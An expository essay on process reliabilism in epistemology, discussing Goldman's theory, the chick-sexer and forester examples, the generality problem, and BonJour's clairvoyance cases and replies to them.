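# Reliabilism about knowledge and the demand for access to one's own faults

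## What knowledge, justification and access to one's faults mean here

Process reliabilism, the best-known form of reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out the view in 1979. On this view, the believer need not be able to see that the process is reliable, and need not notice when it fails. Critics think that a person who cannot tell when she is going wrong lacks something that knowledge or justification requires. Part of the disagreement is over words, because the two sides attach different conditions to "justified", and because "access to one's own reasoning" can mean at least three different abilities.

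A woman works in a hatchery, sorting day-old chicks into males and females. She judges each chick's sex by looking at its rear end, and she is nearly always right, but she can't explain how she does it. When she does put a male among the females, she feels exactly as sure as she does the rest of the time. She picks up the next chick and correctly judges it female. Does she know that the chick is female?

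The job is real. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a practitioner who puts the standard at close to 100 per cent accuracy on 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour, and expert sexers report that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Suppose, to have a number, that the woman in the hatchery gets 98 per cent right at 1,000 an hour. Then she makes 20 mistakes an hour, one every three minutes, and none of them feels any different to her from the other 980 judgments. (That last feature is a stipulation. Whether real experts feel less sure when they are wrong is something to find out by testing them.)

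Horsey argues that people recognise chairs, tigers and faces in much the same way as the chick-sexer recognises the sex of a chick, quickly and accurately but without awareness of the cues they are using. If she doesn't know the sex of the chick, a good deal of ordinary recognition may not be knowledge either. On the other hand, bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they identify a bird they glimpsed too briefly to pick out its features. These identifications are reliable, but bird-watchers still generally want some objective verification of them. Ordinary practice therefore gives some support to both sides.

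### Why being right is not enough

The woman has a true belief about the chick in her hand. So would someone who guessed correctly by tossing a coin, but nobody thinks that the coin-tosser would know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope said so. That belief is also true, but the person has no right to it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates suggests that such beliefs lack a tether, a chain of reasons that holds them in place. This idea led to the traditional account, on which knowledge is justified true belief, and a belief is justified when someone holds it properly.

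Justification in this sense does not guarantee truth. A physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments was plausibly justified in accepting Newton's physics, though Einstein later showed it to be wrong. A belief can also be justified and true without being knowledge. If a normally reliable clock has stopped at three, and someone happens to read it at exactly three o'clock, their belief about the time is justified but true only by luck. Since the 1960s most epistemologists have accepted that cases like this one show that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

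Philosophers disagree about what justification adds to true belief. Some say that a justified belief is one that is likely to be true, and others that it is one the believer holds responsibly. The coin-tosser's belief is unjustified on either view. The choice matters a great deal for the expert in the hatchery, because her belief is about as likely to be true as human beliefs get, yet she can say almost nothing to defend it.

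### Knowing and being justified

Whether a person knows something and whether her belief is justified are separate questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, there is no consensus on whether knowledge requires justification at all. The case of chick sexers has persuaded some philosophers that a person can know something without rationally or justifiably believing it.

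David Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, argues that justification is neither sufficient nor always necessary for knowledge. It is not sufficient because a ticket-holder in a fair lottery does not know that she will lose, however strong her justification becomes as more tickets are added. It is not always necessary because people can forget their reasons and keep their knowledge, and they know the name that goes with a face, "or the sex of the chicken", from cues they could not identify. Hilary Kornblith, in *Knowledge needs no justification* (2008), likewise wants to stop treating justification as a condition for knowledge.

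Robert Nozick's 1981 theory shows what knowledge might be without justification. On his account, a true belief is knowledge when it tracks the truth. This means that if it were false, the person would not believe it by the method she used, and if it were true, she would. Alston (1998) points out in *The distinction applied to knowledge* that this account does not depend on any view of justification. In the hatchery, for most chicks she calls female, the woman would have seen a male if the chick had been male, so she knows its sex. But suppose that an occasional female has a confusing configuration, and the woman would have called it female even if it had been male. She is right about that chick but does not know that it is female, and she could not tell this case from the others. A tracking theorist will readily accept that result, but to a critic it looks like the original complaint again.

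Reliabilists have differed over whether knowledge requires justification. According to Oliveira in *Externalism About Knowledge*, the theories of the late 1960s and early 1970s, including Goldman's first, did without justification. From 1979 Goldman and some others restored it as a condition on knowledge, but one that a belief can meet without the believer having any assurance that it does. So a critic who shows that the expert's belief is unjustified still needs the premise that knowledge requires justification, in the same sense of "justification", to conclude that she fails to know. Lewis cautions that some people simply define justification as whatever turns true opinion into knowledge, and for them the premise is trivially true.

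### Internalism and externalism

Internalists about justification hold that two thinkers who are alike from the inside have the same justification. Externalists hold that two people could share every experience, memory and train of thought and yet differ in justification, because only one of them uses a process that is reliable in her surroundings. Internalists often reply that the victim of a deceiving demon seems no less justified than an ordinary person with the same inner life. A theory is externalist if it makes justification depend on even one external factor, so a mixed view that requires both good reasons and actual reliability is externalist.

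The definition has to change for knowledge, because hardly anyone believes that inner twins always know the same things. One twin's belief may be true and the other's false. Internalism about knowledge is the claim that knowing requires at least one condition that depends wholly on the thinker and her perspective, such as having good enough reasons that she could find by reflecting.

Internalists also disagree about what "inside" covers. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, named the two main answers. Accessibilists say that justification depends on things to which the thinker has some special access, usually through introspection or reflection. Mentalists say that it depends on her mental life, which includes standing states such as memories as well as what is passing through her mind. Feldman and Conee are mentalists, and they argue from pairs of cases. In one pair, an expert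 and a novice get the same good look at a woodpecker. Only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because she knows what woodpeckers look like and he does not, which is a mental difference. From five such examples they generalise that every gain in justification comes from a mental difference. They concede that they have no proof that there are no exceptions.

The chick sexer is a harder case for them than their bird-watcher, who has reasonable beliefs about what a woodpecker looks like. The chick sexer has no beliefs that she could state about what a male chick looks like. An accessibilist who requires access to the cues themselves should probably conclude that her belief lacks support. A mentalist may be able to avoid that conclusion. Training courses for sexers in Japan ran for two years, and if the lasting effects of that training count as part of her mental life,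 then she differs from a novice much as the bird-watcher does, even though she cannot discover the difference by reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether a mentalist should be comfortable with justification that rests on parts of the mind the thinker cannot access.

Having a justification for a belief is different from holding the belief in a justified way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of Ditka, who has good reasons to think that the Bears will win but believes it out of wishful thinking. Many internalists concentrate on the reasons a person has, while reliabilists concentrate on beliefs that people actually hold, since only those have a process behind them. Ditka's belief is unjustified in this second sense.

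### Three demands that critics run together

A critic who objects that the expert cannot see into her own workings might have any of these in mind:

- *Access to grounds*: being able to tell, by reflection, what one's belief rests on.
- *Access to reliability*: having reason to think that the process behind one's belief is a good one.
- *Error detection*: being able to tell, case by case, that a particular belief or answer of one's own is wrong.

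William Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, accepts a mild form of the requirement that a person be able to find the ground of her belief, but rejects the further requirement that she see that the ground is a good one. He thinks that people have a concept of justification because they challenge one another's beliefs and answer the challenges, and a person can only cite what she is able to find. So if correct beliefs about the future of the stock market simply popped into someone's head, they would not be justified, even if they were always correct. They could still be knowledge, because Alston holds that reliable production is sufficient for knowledge. He rejects the further requirement because small children cannot even ask whether a ground is good, and few adults could produce adequate evidence that the authorities they rely on deserve to be relied on.

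The expert has some access to her grounds, since she can say that the chick looked female. Alston, however, takes a ground to consist of only the features that the person's mind actually took account of. If one person recognises a collie by its distinctively collie features and another takes any largish dog for a collie, they may have identical visual experiences but different grounds. On this view the expert's grounds are the cues, which she cannot name. Alston similarly describes recognising an acquaintance by subtle cues that he could not specify however long he reflected. He does not want to rule such beliefs out, so he asks only that a ground be the *sort* of thing that people can generally identify by reflecting. The expert arguably meets this lenient demand, although she fails the strict one.

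A ready answer does not prove access either. Horsey describes reading experiments in which Van Orden and colleagues asked people questions such as "Is it a flower?" and then showed them a word. People often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds before reaching the meaning, although most readers have the impression that they recognise whole words at a glance.

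Error detection has had less attention in this debate than the other two. *Epistemic Desiderata* (Alston 1993) lists the higher-level requirements that philosophers have proposed, including knowing that one's ground is adequate, that one's inference is sound, and that one arrived at the belief reliably. The list does not include spotting one's own false beliefs one at a time. Doing that also differs from telling whether one is justified. The eighteenth-century physicist could have been right about his justification and still had no way to detect that the theory was false. The demand cannot sensibly be for perfect detection, since someone who always caught her mistakes in time would not make any. The version worth discussing is a matter of degree, measured by how much more often a person doubts her wrong answers than her right ones.

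If we change the hatchery case slightly, the woman can have any one of the three abilities without the other two. Suppose first that she sorts chicks by a single visible feature and can name it, but nobody has ever checked how her chicks turned out, and she feels equally sure of all of them. She has access to her grounds but neither of the other abilities. Untrained people are in a similar position. They do slightly better than chance, probably because they take a prominent bead for the mark of a male, and the bead is only weakly correlated with sex.

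Suppose instead that the hatchery keeps her chicks for five or six weeks, until the adult feathers show their sex, and tells her that she was right about 98 in 100. She then has excellent reason to trust her eye, but she still cannot say what it is responding to, and she cannot work out from the figure which 20 of the last thousand she got wrong.

As an example of error detection alone, suppose she feels uneasy about most of the chicks she has misplaced and moves them, usually correctly. She cannot say what prompts the unease or the first judgment, and nobody has told her whether either is reliable. Someone who objects that she merely reacts, and can't *tell* that she was wrong, is asking for a reason to trust the unease. This is again the demand for access to reliability, now applied to the detector.

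The original case left open whether the expert had ever seen her results, and a reader's verdict may well depend on what he assumes about this. A working chick sexer presumably has some idea of her record. Laurence BonJour's Norman, by contrast, is a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea of his record and no evidence that he has such a power.

Alston observes that nobody in these disputes denies the value of having access to one's grounds, or of knowing how good they are. They disagree about whether it is necessary. He even suspects that they don't share a single concept of justification to disagree about, which is one reason to keep asking about knowledge separately. We need argument to decide whether any of the three abilities is a condition on knowing or just a good thing for a knower to have. We need experiments to find out which of them are present in people and in language models, the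 computer programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in prose. The answer may differ for each ability.

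## How a reliable process is said to justify a belief

Reliabilists think that a person can have a justified belief without any of these three abilities, because justification depends on how she came to hold the belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in a note that appeared in 1931. He wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* reprints, he said that perhaps memories are obtained by a reliable process, if "process" means the chain of causes that connects an event with someone's remembering it. People know very little about that chain in their own case.

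According to *Reliabilism* (Olsson 2016), the note attracted little attention, and several philosophers revived the idea about forty years later. One of them, David Armstrong, thought that when a belief not inferred from anything else is knowledge, it reliably indicates the truth, as the reading on a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature. He made this comparison in 1973. A thermometer can be accurate without containing a second one to check it, and reliabilists similarly think that a person can have knowledge without an inner check on their reliability.

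In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) applied the idea to justification. He wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as not, without relying on phrases such as "has good grounds", which themselves need explaining. He first rejected several traditional proposals because plainly unjustified beliefs could satisfy them. He argued that being unable to doubt a belief does not justify it, because someone might have been so dazzled by the office of president that he could not doubt Nixon's word, even after the worst of the Watergate evidence had come out. He also argued that a belief is not justified just because it could not possibly be false, since someone might believe a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning.

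Goldman thought these proposals failed because they ignored what had caused the belief. We count beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones. Beliefs also seem better justified when the process behind them is more reliable. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, and distant glimpses mislead people more often.

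### Goldman's two principles

Slightly simplified, the principles are:

- If a belief comes directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, it is justified.
- If a belief comes directly from a process that does start from other beliefs, it is justified provided that the process is *conditionally* reliable and those other beliefs are themselves justified.

Perception is the main example of a process that does not start from other beliefs, while inference and memory do. A belief that meets neither principle is unjustified. (Later in the paper Goldman adds a condition about further checks that were available to the believer.)

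A process is reliable, as a first approximation, if it tends to produce true beliefs. Its truth ratio is the share of its beliefs that are true. Goldman declined to say how high this ratio must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague about it. The ratio need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests it should be well above half. Goldman also left it vague whether to count only beliefs the process actually produces in the long run, or also those it would produce in realistic circumstances that never arise.

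Reasoning needs a different test, because someone who reasons perfectly from false premises will often reach false conclusions. Goldman therefore judges reasoning by its conditional reliability, which is how often it leads to true beliefs when it starts from true beliefs. He applies the same test to memory, since even a good memory cannot turn a false belief into a true one.

Goldman acknowledges in a note that this has an odd consequence. Suppose that someone reaches a conclusion in ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going right, and that a mistake in any step makes the conclusion wrong. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. Each step is conditionally reliable, so if her starting beliefs were justified, her conclusion is justified too, although such conclusions are wrong about two times in five. Goldman replied that the ordinary notion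 of justification developed without anyone noticing this sort of problem, and that a philosopher who wanted to improve on that notion might be able to strengthen the theory.

An inferred belief is justified only if the beliefs behind it were, and those may rest on other beliefs, so its justification depends on its whole history. Most philosophers had looked only at the believer's state of mind at the time. Goldman grants that a person who reasons well from unjustified beliefs has done as well as anyone could expect, given where he started. But he thinks this sort of merit is not closely related to knowledge, which requires that at least one entire history of the belief be sound. A person may therefore be unable to find out whether her own belief is justified, because the events that matter may be long past or may never have been conscious. Goldman accepts this and compares it to knowing something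 without knowing that one knows it.

### The case for leaving access out

Goldman considered also requiring the believer to believe that her process is reliable, and to have arrived at that second belief by a reliable process. He had two objections. First, animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, so none of their beliefs would be justified. Second, if a reliable origin is not enough to justify the original belief, it is unclear why adding another belief whose only merit is a reliable origin would help.

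Internalists can answer the point about children in two ways. Mentalists such as Feldman and Conee can say that when a toddler sees a dog, her visual experience supports her belief whether or not she ever reflects on it. Other internalists can deny that the belief is justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, philosophers since Descartes have traditionally thought that a belief is justified only if the believer is in a position to produce reasons for it. A philosopher who agrees could say that toddlers have true and useful beliefs but not justified ones. The example is therefore a strong objection to people who demand access to reliability but are unwilling to deny that toddlers have justified beliefs, and a weak objection to mentalists.

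The traditional demand creates a problem for adults too. If every reason needs another reason, the chain must continue forever, circle back, or stop somewhere. Goldman can let it stop at perception, because his principle for beliefs not based on other beliefs requires only a reliable process.

Forgotten evidence makes more trouble for mentalists. Suppose a woman learned years ago, from an excellent source, that Lincoln was born in 1809, and has since forgotten the source. She may be unable to defend the belief if asked. Goldman thinks it is still justified, because it was justified at the start and memory has preserved it. An internalist will reply that she still has grounds for the belief, because the date comes to mind readily and feels familiar, and she has reason to trust what comes to mind that way. Matthias Steup defends a related view about perception. As Olsson describes it, a person's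 sense experiences justify her beliefs if and only if she has a memory impression of past success with both perception and memory.

The two sides would disagree about a second woman who guessed the date correctly years ago, has forgotten that she guessed, and now finds it just as familiar as the first woman does. If present familiarity justifies a belief, both women are justified. On Goldman's theory, only the first woman is justified, because her belief came from a good source, even though neither woman can tell whether she learned the date or guessed it.

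Skilled sorters, such as the woman in the hatchery, also seem to support reliabilism. Goldman mentions savants who cannot report the computations they carry out, and he uses them to argue that someone who simply "sees" that an elementary logical truth holds is also carrying out mental operations, too fast to introspect. If such operations are reliable, the beliefs they produce are justified, even though nobody can describe the operations. Internalists can answer that the expert still has her training, and perhaps her results, as reasons to trust her judgment. A cleaner test would need someone reliable with no training and no record, which is why BonJour's clairvoyant has received so much attention.

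### The generality problem

All of this assumes that we can say which process produced a belief, and Goldman saw that this is difficult. Only a type of process has a truth ratio, because the particular events that led to a belief happened just once. Those events belong to many types, and the generality problem is the question of which type counts.

Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. In forming the belief that it is a maple, she uses vision, classifies a tree by the shape of a leaf, and identifies the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. People are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions, although the window is transparent.

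Conee and Feldman ask reliabilists for a rule that picks out the relevant type of process. The rule must be principled, so that nobody can choose the type after deciding whether the belief is justified. It must also give plausible results and stay true to the idea that justification depends on reliability. A philosopher who recognised just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might get plausible results, but she would be a reliabilist in name only. Conee and Feldman think the prospects for finding such a rule are "worse than bleak".

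The choice of process type makes a large difference when a process has a fault that the believer does not notice. Suppose a forester identifies 1,000 trees by eye. She gets 99 per cent right among the 900 she sees in ordinary conditions, but only 55 per cent right among the other 100, which are in a valley. Nothing seems different to her in the valley, and she is just as confident there.

| | Beliefs | True | False | Share true |
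|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| The valley | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| All together | 1,000 | 946 | 54 | 94.6% |

One of her beliefs in the valley is that a certain tree is an elm. If the process is *identifying trees by eye*, it is 94.6 per cent reliable, and the belief is presumably justified. If the process is *identifying trees by eye in the valley*, it is 55 per cent reliable, and the belief presumably isn't justified. Both descriptions are accurate. An even narrower description is *identifying this tree by eye on this occasion*. That type has only one instance, so its actual record is either 100 per cent or 0 per cent correct, depending on whether the tree is an elm.

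Two reliabilists could therefore agree that a believer need not notice when her process fails, and still disagree about the forester. If one uses the broad type and the other the narrow type, the first will conclude that the fault in the valley barely weakens her justification there, and the second that it destroys her justification without her having any way of knowing. Calling her elm belief justified seems lenient when nearly half of her beliefs in the valley are false, but calling it unjustified seems harsh when she is doing exactly what she does everywhere else.

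One way to soften this is to require less for justification than for knowledge. Olsson explains that in a 1986 book Goldman counted a belief as knowledge only if the process behind it was reliable both over many uses and with respect to that particular belief. On such a view, the forester's general record could justify her 55 true beliefs in the valley without making them knowledge. This would satisfy a critic who feels that she doesn't know her elm is an elm. But we still have to choose a type of process before we can apply Goldman's general requirement, so the problem about justification remains.

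### Trying the replies on the valley

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that we start with the information-processing procedure the person used and divide its uses into smaller groups wherever doing so affects how often the beliefs are true. Being in the valley makes a difference, so the elm belief is grouped with the other beliefs from the valley, at 55 per cent or so, and is unjustified. But we can't stop there, because the truth of a belief is itself a statistically relevant factor, as Lyons (2019) observes in *Algorithm and Parameters*. If we may use it, we can divide the 100 beliefs into 55 true ones and 45 false ones, which gives us one type that is always right and another that is always wrong. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued that Beebe's rule either collapses in this way, so that a belief is justified just when it is true, or fails to pick out a single type.

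Lyons leaves the choice to psychology. He identifies a process partly by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output. Looking up a product in a table and adding repeatedly are different algorithms for multiplication, even though they give the same answers. He also identifies a process by its parameters, which are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as mood, attention, or the contrast in the image on the retina. The day of the week is not a parameter, because no psychological laws involve it. Truth and reliability are not parameters either, so he avoids Beebe's difficulty.

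The implication for the forester depends on why she goes wrong. Suppose a faint haze in the valley blurs the leaves a little without her noticing. The image on her retina then has less contrast, which changes a parameter, so she is using a different and much less reliable process, and her elm belief is unjustified. Suppose instead that the air is clear, but someone has planted the valley with species that look like other species. Her eyes and brain work as they always do, so on Lyons's scheme she is using the same process as before.

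Lyons discusses a similar case, in which a woman identifies birds by a single algorithm and doesn't realise that she does much better with some species than with others. He concludes that all her beliefs about birds may be equally justified, including those about species she consistently gets wrong. Some reliabilists have told him that this is the wrong answer. He defends it by imagining someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. This person gets 2 × 2 right, but his belief that the answer is 4 is no better justified than his other answers. Lyons thinks that if we deny that a bad process justifies the beliefs it happens to get right, we should also accept that a good process justifies the beliefs it happens to get wrong.

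This is the most developed of the replies, and it makes it hard for a philosopher to choose a type to suit the verdict he wants. It leaves part of the forester's problem untouched, though. Lyons deliberately sets aside the question of *where* we should measure a process's reliability. He imagines a process that gives mostly true beliefs by some rocks but not a few feet away, and says that it is not obvious how to decide whether it counts as reliable by the rocks. With the lookalike trees, one and the same process is 99 per cent reliable outside the valley, 55 per cent reliable inside it, and 94.6 per cent reliable over both. We have our three figures back, this time as a choice between surroundings. And if we count all her surroundings together, her justification for a belief about an ordinary tree depends on how often she visits the valley. Had she seen 500 trees in each place, the figure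 for all of them would be 77 per cent. (Some reliabilists count only normal conditions, which raises the question of whether the valley is normal.)

Another approach is to ask how people ordinarily describe the way beliefs are formed. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found in the 1970s that people naming an object overwhelmingly prefer a middle level of description, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of their studies, at least 530 of 540 responses converged on the same middle-level word. Olsson suggested that people might agree about belief-forming processes in the same way. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people film clips in which characters came to conclusions, and asking how the characters had reached them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the viewers converged on the same verbs without any wording to guide them. Their estimates of how reliable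 the processes were also correlated with their judgments of whether the beliefs were justified. The viewers' agreement on verbs is evidence against Conee and Feldman's claim that people will agree on a description only when someone has already mentioned it.

Jönsson's viewers would presumably say the forester *saw* that the tree was an elm. That description puts all 1,000 beliefs together and makes the elm belief justified. But viewers can only estimate how reliable a process is, and a fault nobody has noticed will not affect their estimate. If they found out about the valley, they might well describe what she did there differently. Lyons thinks experiments like this one help to explain people's intuitive judgments about justification, and that whether a belief is justified may be a separate question. Conee and Feldman also object that everyday types are too broad. A hasty glance is enough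 to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not the belief that it has a particular number of leaves.

Goldman has more recently suggested that we can do without a unique type. A man who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can correctly conclude that her way of shooting is reliable, even if he can't describe it in detail. That seems right about her shooting in general. But if she kept missing from one corner of the court, he could not judge her next shot from that corner by her overall record, and the same problem arises with the forester's elm.

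Juan Comesaña replies that everybody has the generality problem. Most epistemologists agree that a person must base her belief on her good evidence, as Ditka failed to do with his belief about the Bears. Comesaña argues that any attempt to explain basing will face the generality problem or something very like it. If other philosophers may use the notion of basing without explaining it, so may reliabilists, who can say that the relevant type is *believing this on the basis of that evidence*. For the forester, this would be believing that a tree is an elm on the basis of a certain look. The 94.6 per cent figure no longer applies, because it is an average over all her trees, and this look might be more or less reliable than most. We would also still have to decide whether to count elms and lookalikes everywhere or only in the valley.

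Michael Bishop reaches a similar conclusion from cases where a person defends a belief by pointing out that she formed it in a reliable way. Suppose the forester learns that she is right about 94.6 per cent of trees. Bishop thinks any plausible theory has to explain why that figure, rather than the figure for some narrower type, bears on her belief about the elm. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that the generality problem is specific to process reliabilism. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's version of reliabilism does not solve the problem. Matheson also argues that evidentialism, on which a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, faces no parallel problem.

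The valley of lookalikes gives Conee and Matheson some support. An evidentialist can assess the elm belief without choosing between the percentages. As long as the forester has heard nothing about the valley, the look of the tree supports her belief there as well as it would anywhere else. Once she learns how badly she does in the valley, she has new evidence and should be much less sure. Bishop is right that an evidentialist still has to explain how a record supports a particular belief, but the explanation can start from the records the forester has. A reliabilist who used only those records would be reintroducing the demand for access to reliability.

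## The clairvoyance cases and the charge of irresponsible belief

The woman in the hatchery is an imperfect test of reliabilism because she also has her training and perhaps her record to support her belief. Ordinary eyesight is no better as a test. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, imagines Alicia, who sees a train approaching the platform. Most people will say she knows it is coming, but they may be assuming that she has good reason to trust her eyes. Even if told to assume she has none, they may still picture an ordinary passenger. BonJour wanted examples of people who were reliable but had nothing else in their favour, so in a 1980 paper he described four clairvoyants.

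### Four clairvoyants

All four believe that the President is in New York City. All four are right, and in each case the belief comes from a clairvoyant power that is working reliably. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, goes through what each of them has to go on:

- Samantha believes that she is clairvoyant, for no reason. She also has evidence that the President is somewhere else.
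- Casper believes in his power for no reason too. He has no evidence about the President, but he has often tried to confirm the power and failed.
- Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power, and she goes on believing in hers.
- Norman has no evidence either way about where the President is, about whether clairvoyance is possible, or about whether he has it.

The first three cases are only a limited problem for reliabilism. BonJour himself suggests that an externalist could handle Samantha's case by requiring that the believer have no good reason to think her belief false, and the cases of Casper and Maud by requiring that she have no good reason to think such beliefs unreliable. Both requirements rule out *defeaters*, which remove the justification a belief would otherwise have. A reliabilist can add both requirements while keeping most of the theory.

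Norman meets both conditions and isn't ignoring anything. If his belief is unjustified, it must be because he lacks a reason to think that it is true, and reliabilism was supposed to make such a reason unnecessary. The argument therefore depends on this case. BonJour allows for two versions of it. In one, Norman believes without justification that he is clairvoyant, and accepts the belief about the President partly for that reason. In the other, he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant and simply finds himself with the belief about the President. BonJour thinks that Norman is irresponsible in both.

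BonJour also imagines that Norman has ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and must bet either on that belief or on his belief about the President. BonJour says the rational choice is the Attorney General. That seems right, although an observer who knew about Norman's power could treat his belief as evidence and would happily bet on the President. Norman doesn't know about the power, so he can't reason that way. A reliabilist can accept BonJour's answer and still say that Norman knows where the President is, but she then has to allow that a person may know something and be foolish to rely on it, and most people expect knowledge to be more useful than that.

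In 1990 Keith Lehrer offered a case that does not involve the supernatural. An experimental surgeon puts a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to think of it. He has no idea the device is there, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp does not know this. Because Lehrer's verdict is about knowledge rather than justification, it also challenges philosophers such as Kornblith who do not think that knowledge requires justification.

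### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out BonJour's argument in roughly this way:

1. If an externalist theory of knowledge is right, the outside conditions that turn a true belief into knowledge also make it justified.
2. On such a theory, Norman's belief is knowledge.
3. So, on such a theory, Norman's belief is justified.
4. But Norman's belief is not justified.
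5. So externalist theories of knowledge are mistaken.

A process reliabilist about justification seems committed to step 3 even without steps 1 and 2. A philosopher who separates knowledge from justification can reject step 1 and say that Norman knows where the President is, although his belief is unjustified. The drawback is that some people will then know things that it would be irrational for them to believe.

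Everyone else has to decide about step 4. One reason to accept it is that it seems true, but Zalabardo points out two difficulties with relying on this. Many people are convinced that clairvoyance does not exist, so they may not succeed in imagining a reliable clairvoyant. They may also find it hard to believe that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance, since nearly everyone they know has plenty. BonJour chose odd cases to keep readers from supplying hidden reasons for the belief, but the oddness may lead them to supply hidden reasons against it.

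BonJour also cannot easily appeal to intuition, because he concedes that people commonly credit one another with knowledge when nothing beyond reliability seems to be present. He replies that common sense deserves at most a weak presumption in its favour. On Zalabardo's reading, BonJour's real argument is about responsibility and has two premises. The first is that reliabilism counts some beliefs as justified even though the believer, given his own view of his situation, is irresponsible in holding them. The second is that no belief held irresponsibly in this way is justified. BonJour thinks that "part of one's epistemic duty is to reflect critically upon one's beliefs". If Norman had done this, he would have noticed that, as far as he could tell, he had no way of knowing where the President was, and he would have given up his belief about it.

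BonJour supports the second premise with a comparison to ethics. We would hesitate to call an action morally justified if the agent meant it to do harm, even if it had the best possible consequences. This comparison fits Samantha better than Norman. She holds her belief despite evidence that it is false, much as the agent acts expecting to do harm. Norman is more like someone who presses a button with no idea what it does and happens to save a life. We might call that reckless, but whether it was depends on what else he could have done.

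### Has Norman neglected a duty?

A duty to believe only what one has reason to believe seems to require some control over one's beliefs. Alston argued that we do not have enough. Someone watching the rain can't stop believing that it is raining just by deciding to, and Norman may be no more able to drop his belief about the President. BonJour replies that even if Norman cannot help having the belief, he could avoid reasoning or acting from it. That is fair, but it shifts the complaint from Norman's having the belief to his use of it, and the original question was whether the belief was justified.

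Alston's reply also creates a problem for reliabilists. He wanted to judge beliefs by what is good from the point of view of getting at the truth, rather than by duty, and a critic can restate the objection in those terms: it is bad to have beliefs one has no reason to trust. Alston would partly agree, because he thought that beliefs that just pop into someone's head are unjustified, even if they can be knowledge. So a reliabilist who fully accepts Alston's view can say that Norman has knowledge, but not that his belief is justified.

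Robert Fogelin doubts there is any general duty to reflect on where one's beliefs come from. As Hauptli reports, he points to the sense that tells people how their limbs are placed. Most people have never heard of this sense, and those who think there are only five senses hold a belief inconsistent with its existence. But someone who believes, without looking, that her legs are slightly apart is not being irresponsible. An internalist can answer that she has a lifetime's experience of being right about her legs, while Norman has no such experience with his beliefs about Presidents. This answer seems correct, but it means the duty can't require people to have actually reflected, only something weaker, such as having reasons they could find if the question came up.

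Zalabardo accepts BonJour's idea of responsible belief but denies that Norman falls short of it. He describes Clara, who is lost in the souk in Marrakech and feels sure which way her hotel lies. If she has a map in her bag and doesn't look at it, she has not done her best to find out. If she has no map and there is nobody to ask, her sense of direction is all she has, and we can't accuse her of neglecting anything. Zalabardo concludes that a belief is irresponsible from the believer's own point of view only if she has failed to do her best, *by her lights*, to find out whether it is true. BonJour doesn't say what else Norman could have consulted. Perhaps every source Norman knows of is out of his reach or, in his opinion, not worth consulting.

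This makes responsible belief rather easy. If Clara distrusts everyone in Marrakech for no good reason, she can ignore the people offering her directions and still have done her best by her lights. And BonJour can say that Norman had another option, which was to have no opinion. Clara has to walk in some direction, but nothing in the story forces Norman to take a view on where the President is. Truetemp is easier to criticise than either of them. He has noticed something odd about his own thoughts, and a thermometer would settle the matter in a minute. (Lehrer complicates this by adding that the device itself makes Truetemp accept the thoughts without reflection.)

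Even if Norman has done his best, it doesn't follow that his belief is justified. Following J. L. Austin, many externalists distinguish a justification, which makes what someone did right, from an excuse, which only protects him from blame. Lawyers disagree about which of these a person has if he injures someone who only seemed to be attacking him. If a person can be blameless because he has an excuse, Zalabardo's defence of Norman removes the charge of irresponsibility but does not show that reliabilists are right to call his belief justified.

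The same distinction might help a reliabilist. If being blameless is not enough for justification, perhaps deserving some blame does not rule it out. Norman could then be like a man who hits a stranger for no reason, unaware that the stranger was about to stab him. Some people would say the man's act was justified, although he deserves no credit. Others find that absurd, and they will find it equally absurd to call Norman's belief justified. A reliabilist who makes this argument separates justification from anything we would praise Norman for. BonJour responds that externalists may use the word that way, but are then no longer discussing the traditional idea of justification.

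### Revising the theory to exclude Norman

Many reliabilists prefer to agree that Norman's belief is unjustified and explain why in a way that fits their theory. Goldman first said that Norman does have evidence against his being clairvoyant, and that this evidence defeats his belief. But BonJour had specified that Norman has no such evidence, so this reply in effect denies that the case is possible as described. According to Zalabardo, Goldman later seemed less confident of the reply.

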